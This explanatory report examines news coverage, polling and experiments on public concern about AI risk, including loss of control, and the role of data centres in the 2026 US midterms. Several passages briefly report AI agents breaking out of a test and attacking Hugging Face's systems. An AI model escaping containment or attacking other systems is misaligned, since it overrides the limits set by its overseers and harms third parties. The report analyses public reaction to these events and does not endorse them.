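*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts the AI risks that English-language outlets in six countries reported between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers searched a global news database for 40 AI-related terms and were able to download 31,252 articles from recognised news sites. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 12,385 articles, about 40%, that mentioned a harm from AI, and sorted each harm into one of seven categories. The researchers checked the sorting against 300 harms they had classified by hand, and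 it scored 0.90, where 1 means no errors.

In the United States, 37% of these articles reported economic, social or environmental harm, and 31% reported deliberate misuse such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Discrimination, misinformation and failures of AI safety each appeared in about 20%. The safety category includes unreliable chatbots as well as loss of control, so probably well below 20% of the articles were about machines escaping human control.

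*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study by the same researchers, separates the two by giving existential risks their own category. That category covers human extinction, loss of control and AI that works against human interests. The study used the same database and period but covered 27 countries and 42,853 articles, of which 16,312 mentioned a harm.

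| Type of risk | Share of articles that mentioned a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal (including economic risks, 25.3%, and deception, 18.5%) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and bias) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance on AI) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as abusive images) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The 7.2% is about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all AI articles in the sample. Economic risks such as job losses appeared about three and a half times as often.

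The true figure could be somewhat lower. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' less often in this study, scoring only 0.60 overall. In the categories the researchers kept, the model found at least 70% of the harms that belonged there, but in some categories little more than 60% of the harms it assigned were correct. If 65% of the 1,180 articles concerned existential risk, and the model found 70% of all such articles, the true number would be 1,180 × 0.65 / 0.7, or about 1,100. If it found 90% of them, the number would be about 850, or 5% of the articles that mentioned a harm.

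The researchers also counted some stories about loss of control under other headings, such as economic risk for a warning that AI could make the financial system too complex for anyone to control. In the six-country study, 9% of articles were in a category that includes people gradually losing their ability to decide for themselves. Both samples leave out most paywalled articles, so they probably underrepresent the newspapers that politicians and officials read.

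In the 27-country study, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. In the six-country study's American articles on AI safety, right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control over civilisation, while left-wing outlets wrote more about weak safeguards. This fits the 2023 poll in which Trump's voters were more worried than Biden's about AI harming humanity. Democrats are now more fearful than Republicans, so either the coverage has changed since October 2024 or voters take their views from something other than the outlets they read. The American comparison is rather weak, because only about 460 of its 7,893 articles came from right-wing outlets.

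### Coverage in early 2026

In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles published by 500 outlets around the world between January and June 2026. Sanchis works for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for public relations departments. She found that AI news had become more critical, with negative articles rising from 13% of the total in 2025 to 28% and positive ones falling from 57% to 47%.

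Journalists' attention was shifting from human control of AI to other risks. AI operating "beyond meaningful human oversight" was the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. It ranked fifth among the sources of distrust cited in the coverage, at 13%, behind job losses (20%), misinformation (19%), cybercrime (18%) and loss of privacy (15%).

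"Beyond meaningful human oversight", the category behind the 13%, is much broader than loss of control, which made up 7% in the 27-country study, so the two figures don't show that coverage of loss of control had nearly doubled since then. The broader category could include a welfare office that lets software reject claims without anyone checking them. Sanchis also tracked 16 story lines over time, including "AI is out of control" and "AI as an existential threat". Neither was among the top four, which were AI's productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race between countries. AI stayed in the news while journalists' idea of the danger shifted, which is consistent with Hilgartner and Bosk's model.

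Reports of specific incidents show a similar emphasis on harms that have already happened. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, sorted media reports into 14 themes and highlighted several, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The underlying monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Because fake videos have already harmed people, a monitor of incidents will contain far more about them than about an AI takeover, however many articles it draws on.

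Few researchers have studied this coverage. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, and only eight (3.2%) analysed news media. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks, was almost absent from the empirical studies.

### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. The newspapers published very few until 2015. Coverage then grew to a peak in 2019, declined, and surged in 2023. The surge followed an ordinary product launch, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, rather than an accident or a warning.

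*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage after ChatGPT's release was also more cautious and even alarmist, with more attention to AI's risks and less to AI as a solution to other problems.

The growth in AI coverage would have given readers more articles about human control even without the change in tone. If a newspaper ran 100 articles about AI in 2022 and 400 in 2023, and 3% concerned human control in both years, the number of such articles would have risen from three to 12. That increase would not appear in a study that reported only percentages.

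Journalists wrote about losing control of AI long before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz (2017) analyzed 30 years of New York Times coverage and found growing concern about loss of control, alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare (cited in Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026, *Method, Mind, and Morality*).

Two public letters followed ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement described no new danger, but it made news because its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

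The March letter also raised the question of whether to slow down AI development, on which people could take a side without technical knowledge. Anthis and colleagues analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals, some in 2021 and others in 2023. They found three main debates about AI. One centred on whether to slow down or speed up its development, and the other two concerned how developers create it and whether it is a tool or something more like a mind. The slowdown debate is the closest to de Garis's question, though the study cannot show how much the letter contributed to it.

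Neither yearly article counts nor polls can separate the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT. OpenAI also released GPT-4 about a week before the first letter. Pew's measure of concern about AI jumped between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and its next survey in 2023. GPT-4 and both letters came out between those surveys, while ChatGPT was still gaining users. But the extinction statement can't have caused the result of the Reuters poll in which 61% saw a threat to civilisation, because Reuters published the poll in mid-May 2023, two weeks before the statement.

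### The events of July to September 2026

The events of 2026 also came close together. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and AI employees published a letter. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and training pauses followed.

These events were news for different reasons. The attack had a named victim and the company responsible admitted it, so journalists no longer had to rely on hypothetical examples of AI agents escaping a test. But, like the accident at Three Mile Island, it left no damage that anyone could photograph. The employees' letter, like the letters of 2023, was news mainly because of who had written it. Amodei's essay was surprising because AI companies compete to develop better models faster. The pauses showed that at least one company would accept some delay.

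No content analysis discussed here covers these months. Sanchis' sample ends in June 2026, and the academic samples end in 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how many stories each event produced or how many of them concerned human control. A reporter could cover the attack on Hugging Face purely as a hacking story, and cybercrime was already gaining attention before July.

In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, most Americans said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Some were probably exaggerating, but the news evidently reached a lot of people. Yet hardly anyone told pollsters that AI was the country's biggest problem, and fear of losing control does not seem to have risen. One reason may be that most people already thought loss of control was possible, so an example did not surprise them.

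Search data could fill part of this gap, but no published series seems to separate searches about losing control of AI from searches for AI products. Google's public charts can also mislead, because a term charted on its own is shown as a percentage of its own peak. If searches for "AI takeover" rose from 2 to 20 per million, its line would go from 10 to 100. If searches for "ChatGPT" rose from 5,000 to 6,000 per million in the same week, its line would go only from 83 to 100, even though the increase was more than 50 times larger. Charting both terms together puts them on the same scale, but "AI takeover" would then appear as a flat line near zero.

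### Conflict, promotion and film

Anthropic's experience suggests that conflict attracts more coverage than warnings do. Anthropic had stressed the dangers of AI for years, yet it received only 4% of the coverage of AI companies in 2025, compared with 22% for OpenAI, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation and Anthropic’s ‘good guy’ play isn’t changing*. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's share rose to 17%, which Sanchis attributes to its clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI. This is plausible because the clashes, unlike the warnings, were new. But commercial success could also have increased Anthropic's coverage, and the 2025 and 2026 samples cover different numbers of markets.

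Conflict between prominent people can also put human control in the news. Sanchis describes an exchange in the Financial Times in June 2026. Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, proposed allowing "non-human corporations" run by AI agents. Four days later, the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that such companies could exploit legal and political systems and operate beyond meaningful human control. No accident prompted the exchange, and it was closer to de Garis's question than most AI news because it concerned how much power people should hand to machines.

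Commercial promotion probably generates much more coverage than either conflict or warnings, but it presents AI mainly as a product or an investment. Company executives made up more than half of the commentators in Sanchis' sample, academics 14% and trade unions 1%. Vicsek and colleagues had coders read 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022. The tone was generally cautious, but it was more positive when only the people developing or selling an AI tool discussed it. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely favourable and focused on economics.

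Films do little to explain when AI coverage increases. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and AI coverage surged in 2023. Films may affect how journalists describe AI once they have another reason to write about it. Horvathova, in a dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined how British news about existential risk used science-fiction narratives. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) built an index of "AI anxiety" from European and American newspaper headlines, based on how far they present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. These methods can detect such imagery, but they can't show whether readers would be less afraid without it.

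### Is talk of catastrophe marketing?

Some critics argue that warnings of catastrophe are a form of promotion, because a company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The warnings may also distract from harms the company could fix now, such as biased decisions, and encourage rules that large companies can afford but small rivals can't. The Reuters Institute's article, which is mainly about uncritical reporting, also criticises sensationalist stories about killer robots and "wild claims" about existential risk.

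Anthropic's case gives the charge some support. Sanchis writes that the company's "good guy" positioning "finally paid off" in 2026, and advises public relations departments to learn from it. An executive could reasonably conclude from this that warnings backed by consistent behaviour are good for business.

Anthropic received 4% of the coverage in 2025, less than would be expected if warnings alone were effective advertising. Many people who issue warnings have no product to sell, including academics who signed the 2023 letters and the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. The training pauses are even harder to explain as marketing, because a company that stops training loses time to its competitors. A sceptic could answer that a short pause loses little time and gains public trust.

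The warnings could be true even if they had a commercial motive, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of it. But the accusation could matter politically whether or not it is true, because voters who believe it will discount warnings from the people who know most about the systems.

### Is it a moral panic?

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularised the term "moral panic" in the 1970s to describe widespread alarm out of proportion to the threat. News coverage of AI does not fit this description well. Existential risk appeared in less than 3% of the AI articles in the 27-country sample, and Sanchis found risk coverage "generally moderate rather than alarmist", although more severe in Europe. Public fear of losing control also barely changed between August 2025 and October 2026, whereas panics usually rise and fall quickly.

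Whether the coverage is out of proportion depends on how large the danger is, and counting articles can't measure that. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million might find even 3% excessive, while Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, could reasonably think 3% is far too little.

João Magalhães, a researcher at the University of Manchester, criticises journalists for almost the opposite reason. The university's *Less hype, more drama* describes how he and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but they also tended to present its impact as unavoidable, even if its course was uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology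 companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. If he is right, the coverage may have discouraged political action more than it spread panic, because readers who think nobody can stop AI have little reason to vote on it.

### Coverage as cause or effect

Even if coverage and public attention rose together, the coverage might not have come first. Editors can see which stories people read, and they commission more of the same. After ChatGPT's release, millions of people tried it, so newspapers had a ready audience for articles about AI. Daily or hourly data would help show which rose first. If searches about losing control of AI rose just after a story appeared, and had not been rising before, the story probably caused the increase.

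Polls taken before and after an event have a different weakness, because they also capture the effects of anything else that happened in between. Suppose Gallup's figure for technology had risen from below 0.5% in July 2026 to 4% in October. OpenAI's admission about the attack, Amodei's essay and the training pauses all came between the two surveys, as did a rise in petrol prices and much of the midterm election campaign. The polls could not show which of the AI events had caused the increase, or how much higher the figure would have been if petrol prices had not risen.

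A better comparison is possible when an event happens partway through a survey. People interviewed the day before and the day after should differ little except in what they have heard. This works only if interviewers reach the same kinds of people on both days, and it measures only the immediate effect. An increase that disappeared within a week would be too brief to meet the first of the three tests.

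## Experiments on what makes people care or act

Unlike polls taken before and after an event, experiments can isolate the effect of a message, because researchers randomly assign what participants read and then compare the groups. The setting is less realistic, however, since most participants read the material because they are paid to.

### A politician's statement about AI

The largest of these experiments suggests that politicians may have little to gain from talking about AI. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They preregistered the study, publicly recording their plan in advance. A control group of 3,304 read nothing, and everyone else read one of three short statements about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In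 the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the effects uncertain and promised to do both.

The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and why. To measure mobilization, they asked whether people would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

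| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The estimate for the pessimistic statement has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the real effect could be anything from a fall of about two points to a rise of about three. A politician who only warned about lost jobs would probably have little effect on how many people sign.

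The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign any petition. Its uncertainty may have left them unsure which petition to support. The politician's promise to act may instead have made a petition seem unnecessary, and the alarm in the pessimistic statement may have offset this effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every statement combined a prediction with a promise.

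The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, have not emphasized AI. If they are right, it will be hard for AI to become an issue on which parties take opposing sides.

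Willingness to sign fell by about five points in the United States for both the optimistic and the balanced statement. In Germany and Italy it fell by between one and three points, too little to distinguish from chance. The differences between the countries could also be due to chance, so the results don't show that only Americans react this way.

People over 65 were an exception to the general pattern. The pessimistic statement raised their willingness to sign by 6.7 points. It also raised willingness by about five points among people not in work, education or training, but these may be largely the same people, since nearly a quarter of the sample was retired. The researchers looked at a dozen subgroups, so one or two such results could be due to chance. If the effect among older people is real, it matters more than its size suggests, because they vote at higher rates than the young.

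### After the 2026 campaign

Battiston and colleagues finished their main survey just before the 2024 American presidential election. Between then and the 2026 midterm campaign, many Americans heard about AI agents breaking into another company's systems, or about an AI company's chief executive asking for a slowdown. A short statement probably has less effect on people who have already heard a lot about a subject, so the fall in willingness to sign and the rise in demand for intervention might both be smaller now.

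The fictitious politician also had no party and no opponent. The theory of issue evolution holds that voters learn what to think about an issue by watching party leaders disagree. If that is right, the experiment left out the main thing that could make AI divisive. A Republican who reads that a Democratic governor wants to restrict AI has a partisan reason to take a side, which the experiment didn't give its participants.

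The results are even less informative about human dominance, because all three statements were about jobs, wages and productivity, and none mentioned machines escaping human control. A warning about extinction might do more to make people act because the stakes are higher, or less because the danger seems remote.

### Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake images. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords report similarly said that exaggerated fears for human existence must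 not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. This objection assumes that people have a limited amount of attention or worry.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, run between February and June 2024, that tested the objection that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. The 10,800 participants were American, apart from 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would not vary between groups.

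Participants then rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capacity for immediate harm, and in the first experiment they raised those ratings by 0.18. In every group of the third experiment, participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

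One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance. It was probably a fluke, since it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

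The experiments are good evidence that fear of extinction does not make people less worried about AI's other harms. They are weaker evidence about attention, which can be scarce in newsrooms and parliaments even if people can worry about several harms at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the finding does not show what happens to funding and regulatory attention, which was the House of Lords' concern. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

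A campaigner who warns about losing control of AI is therefore unlikely to make voters care less about layoffs. One coalition could campaign on both worries, although its leaders would still have to decide which to put first.

### A book event at Harvard

A short talk can also change how likely people think catastrophe is, at least among those who choose to attend. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to an event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. Co-author Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Afterward, the audience asked questions.

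*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Of the 15 who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

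Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. People who attend a talk about a book with that title may also be unusually open to its argument. We therefore can't use the results to predict how a random group of voters would react to the same talk. The matched sample also excludes half of the people in the room.

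There was also no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they sensed what the speaker wanted. Admitting a random half of the people who wanted seats, and surveying both halves at the same times, would have controlled for the effect of answering twice, but not for the wish to please the speaker.

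The survey still improves on the votes de Garis took at the end of his talks, because it recorded what people thought beforehand. But it had no questions about whether they planned to do anything about the risk, or whether the risk would affect how they voted in elections.

### Warnings about jobs, children and extinction

Written warnings also affect people's views, and their content seems to matter more than their style. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid Americans to read several pages about AI between January and May 2026, and analysed 815 responses. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Most read neutral explanations, and it made little or no difference whether these described AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think".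 But the 97 people who read excerpts about catastrophic risks and other major harms changed their views of AI substantially. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test, and careful readers may be easier to influence than voters.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that extinction is a poor theme for getting people to act. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average and messages about children also did well, while those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly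 with Trump voters.

The method ranks messages against each other, but without a control group that saw no message, it can't show whether any of them works. For example, a message about jobs would rank above one about extinction whether they got 2% and 1% of people to write to their representative or 40% and 20%. Battiston and colleagues did have such a control group, and their pessimistic statement about jobs left willingness to sign almost unchanged. Jobs may therefore be the most effective of several themes that all have little effect.

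Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could skew its result. One odd line about a chatbot therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and a badly written message about extinction could do the same for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that campaigners should start with everyday harms, work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns. However, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, which would be surprising if wording alone explained the result.

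Participants in the focus groups cared a lot about employment but seldom connected it with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. This complicates campaigning on jobs. Messages about children's safety may have an advantage, since parents already expect governments to regulate what companies sell to children. Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor Battiston and colleagues tested messages about electricity bills or data centres, so their results can't show whether these local issues would mobilize people more than jobs do.

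### Making the danger feel closer

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that experts expected transformative AI at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses to happen or their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. These results give little support to the idea that people give AI low priority because its dangers seem far off.

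This is evidence, though not decisive, that distance in time is not the main reason for AI's low priority. Participants seem not to have believed the early dates, since their own expectations about job losses hardly moved, so the danger would not have felt close to them. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024. A forecast for 2026 may also have sounded less believable then than it would after this year's events.

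Showing people a machine doing their own work may be more effective than giving them a date. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of AI doing the main task of their job. The videos affected support for restrictions on technology, such as an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution. Campaigners can't film a loss of human control in the same way, so the technique is more useful to those who talk about jobs than to those who talk about human dominance.

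### Candidates and trade-offs

To measure how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues, researchers can ask people to choose between invented candidates whose positions vary at random. Suppose candidates who promise to restrict AI win 53% of their pairings and those who promise to leave it alone win 47%. Researchers can then compare that six-point difference with the difference made by a candidate's position on abortion or taxes. Such an experiment would probably still overstate the importance of AI, because it shows people positions on AI that they might never have looked for.

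In *Who can assert ownership over automation?* (2024), Borwein and others examined support for candidates who promise to protect workers. According to a summary by Battiston and colleagues, messages about protecting workers were less effective when the threat was automation and AI than when it was offshoring or immigration. One possible reason is that voters can blame foreigners for offshoring and immigration, whereas many voters use and like the software that threatens their jobs. That would be a problem for a party that hoped to campaign on AI as parties have on immigration. But the study concerned workers' livelihoods, and voters might judge a candidate who promised to keep humans in charge quite differently.

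*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a related method in which people chose between proposals for regulating AI. Their choices can show which rules they prefer, but not whether they would vote against their usual party to get them.

### From saying to doing

Most of these studies measured what people said, which can be very different from what they do. In the petition experiment, about 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed, roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would. Some may have given up because the link to Change.org appeared only at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the three-point drop applies only to intentions, and the effect on real signatures is unknown. If signatures fell in the same proportion as intentions, 10,000 people would produce about 280 signatures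 instead of 300.

The people who signed a petition were more cautious about AI than those who only said they would. Optimists made up about a quarter of the people in the control group who were willing to sign, but the optimistic petition received only 12% of actual signatures. The balanced petition received slightly more than half and the pessimistic one 36%. People who act on AI may therefore favour restrictions more than polls of intentions suggest.

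The effects on opinion did not last either. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had fallen in the meantime, and either event could have made people forget the few paragraphs they had read about automation.

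Unlike these experiments, a campaign repeats its message for months. Repetition might make small effects large, or it might bore people, and an experiment with a single reading can't show which. Campaigns also reach people who are barely paying attention. Among participants who made fewer than three mistakes on questions about the statement, Battiston and colleagues found a drop in willingness to sign of more than six points, about twice the drop in the full sample. Most voters would pay much less attention to a politician's remarks on AI than those participants paid to the statement.

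## Elections, parties and governments in 2025 and 2026

Before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, and the head of a leading AI developer had called for a slowdown. The elections were therefore the first major chance to see whether such events affect votes. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. AI came up in many campaigns, mostly because of data centres.

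### What voters told pollsters

The best evidence about voters' reasons is the AP Voter Poll, conducted by the research firm SSRS for the Associated Press and six other media organisations. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that the poll covered more than 100,000 voters in all 50 states, with a margin of error of 0.6 points. In an early release based on nearly 80,000 respondents, 23% called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote, another 33% called them a major factor, and 57% expected AI mostly to hurt society.

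The 56% total is weak evidence that AI is a central issue, because voters rated each factor separately and could call as many of them crucial as they liked. About nine in ten said the cost of living was crucial or major, and corruption scored about as high. A slim majority called corruption crucial and about half said the same of high prices, so the "crucial" answers for those two and AI add up to more than 120%. Niemi and Bartels' findings are another reason to doubt that such ratings show how people decide.

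The results were very different when voters had to pick the top issue facing the country. About four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving about 30% for all other issues combined. None of these results count towards the first of the three tests, which requires an open-ended question. In Gallup's open-ended polling, the figure for all of technology was 1%.

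The wording is a bigger problem than the list, because the question combined AI with data centres. News organisations in the consortium described what seems to be the same result in different ways. The Associated Press, in a story published by Boston 25 News, reported that about a quarter of voters called AI crucial. NBC's 23% was about data centres, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) referred to "AI data centers". Voters worried about their well water and voters worried about human extinction could both have answered "crucial", and the result doesn't separate them.

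### Why people oppose data centres

In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed the construction of data centres in their communities, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by the researchers who ran the survey. When asked to explain why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the companies behind it.

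Fear of losing control would most likely be in that last group, along with fear of fake videos, dislike of billionaires and many other concerns. If 13% of the voters who called AI and data centres crucial had the same distrust in mind, they would make up about 3% of the electorate. This is a rough guide, since the two surveys had different questions and respondents, but it suggests how far the 23% might fall if pollsters asked about human control alone.

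Some campaigners think the local complaints express a deeper fear. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' angst about being replaced by AI. His view has some merit, because data centres are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see and can object to at a planning meeting. CBS News also found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one.

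But when Steinhauser explained what he meant by being replaced, he spoke of lost jobs and livelihoods, along with energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs". The residents in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* complained of noise, falling property values and the use of power and water. Voters may therefore associate data centres with AI but not with rule by machines.

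### Campaigns about local costs

A year earlier, in November 2025, Democrats won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia after campaigns in which electricity costs were a key issue. In Georgia they ousted two Republicans from the commission that regulates utilities. Georgia Power's charges had gone up six times in two years, to about $175 a month for a typical household, and one of the winners, Peter Hubbard, accused the commission of "rubber-stamping" the increases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). According to Fortune (2025), opposition to data centres appeared to have resonated with voters, but no exit poll had yet shown whether people had data centres in mind when they voted.

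In 2026 the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his Senate campaign in Ohio. He and his allies attacked the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, for supporting tax breaks for the companies that build them. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) reports that Brown promised to take on the "crypto/data center crowd" and that he won by 49.7% to 45.5%. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had earlier called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

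The contest for governor of Texas was also about local effects. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, beat the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, who had said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, Abbott announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. Hinojosa called the pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction.

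Reporters describe both campaigns as fights over tax breaks, permits and electricity, not extinction. In Texas the two sides had also moved closer together by the end. Abbott and Hinojosa both said they wanted to stop new data centres, and they argued about whether Abbott meant it. When one party gives way because its position is unpopular, the issue may still affect votes, but it does not produce the lasting opposition between parties that the second test requires.

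The campaign closest to the question of human control was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Because both candidates campaigned on AI safety, the result does not show whether voters supported it.

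### Did data centres help Democrats win?

Some evidence suggests that they did. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. This is partly because Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres (76% against 52%). But the researchers found a link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic even after accounting for party loyalty, ideology and demographics.

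The link could run in either direction. Donald Trump defended data centres loudly before the election, saying that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have one. Someone who already disliked Trump might have turned against data centres because he supported them. A single survey can't rule this out, but interviewing the same people before and after the parties took sides might.

CBS News (2026) found that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. It attributed the Democratic victory mainly to the economy, the issue that had helped Trump win in 2024. With prices rising and an unpopular president in office, Democrats would probably have gained many seats even if no data centres had been built.

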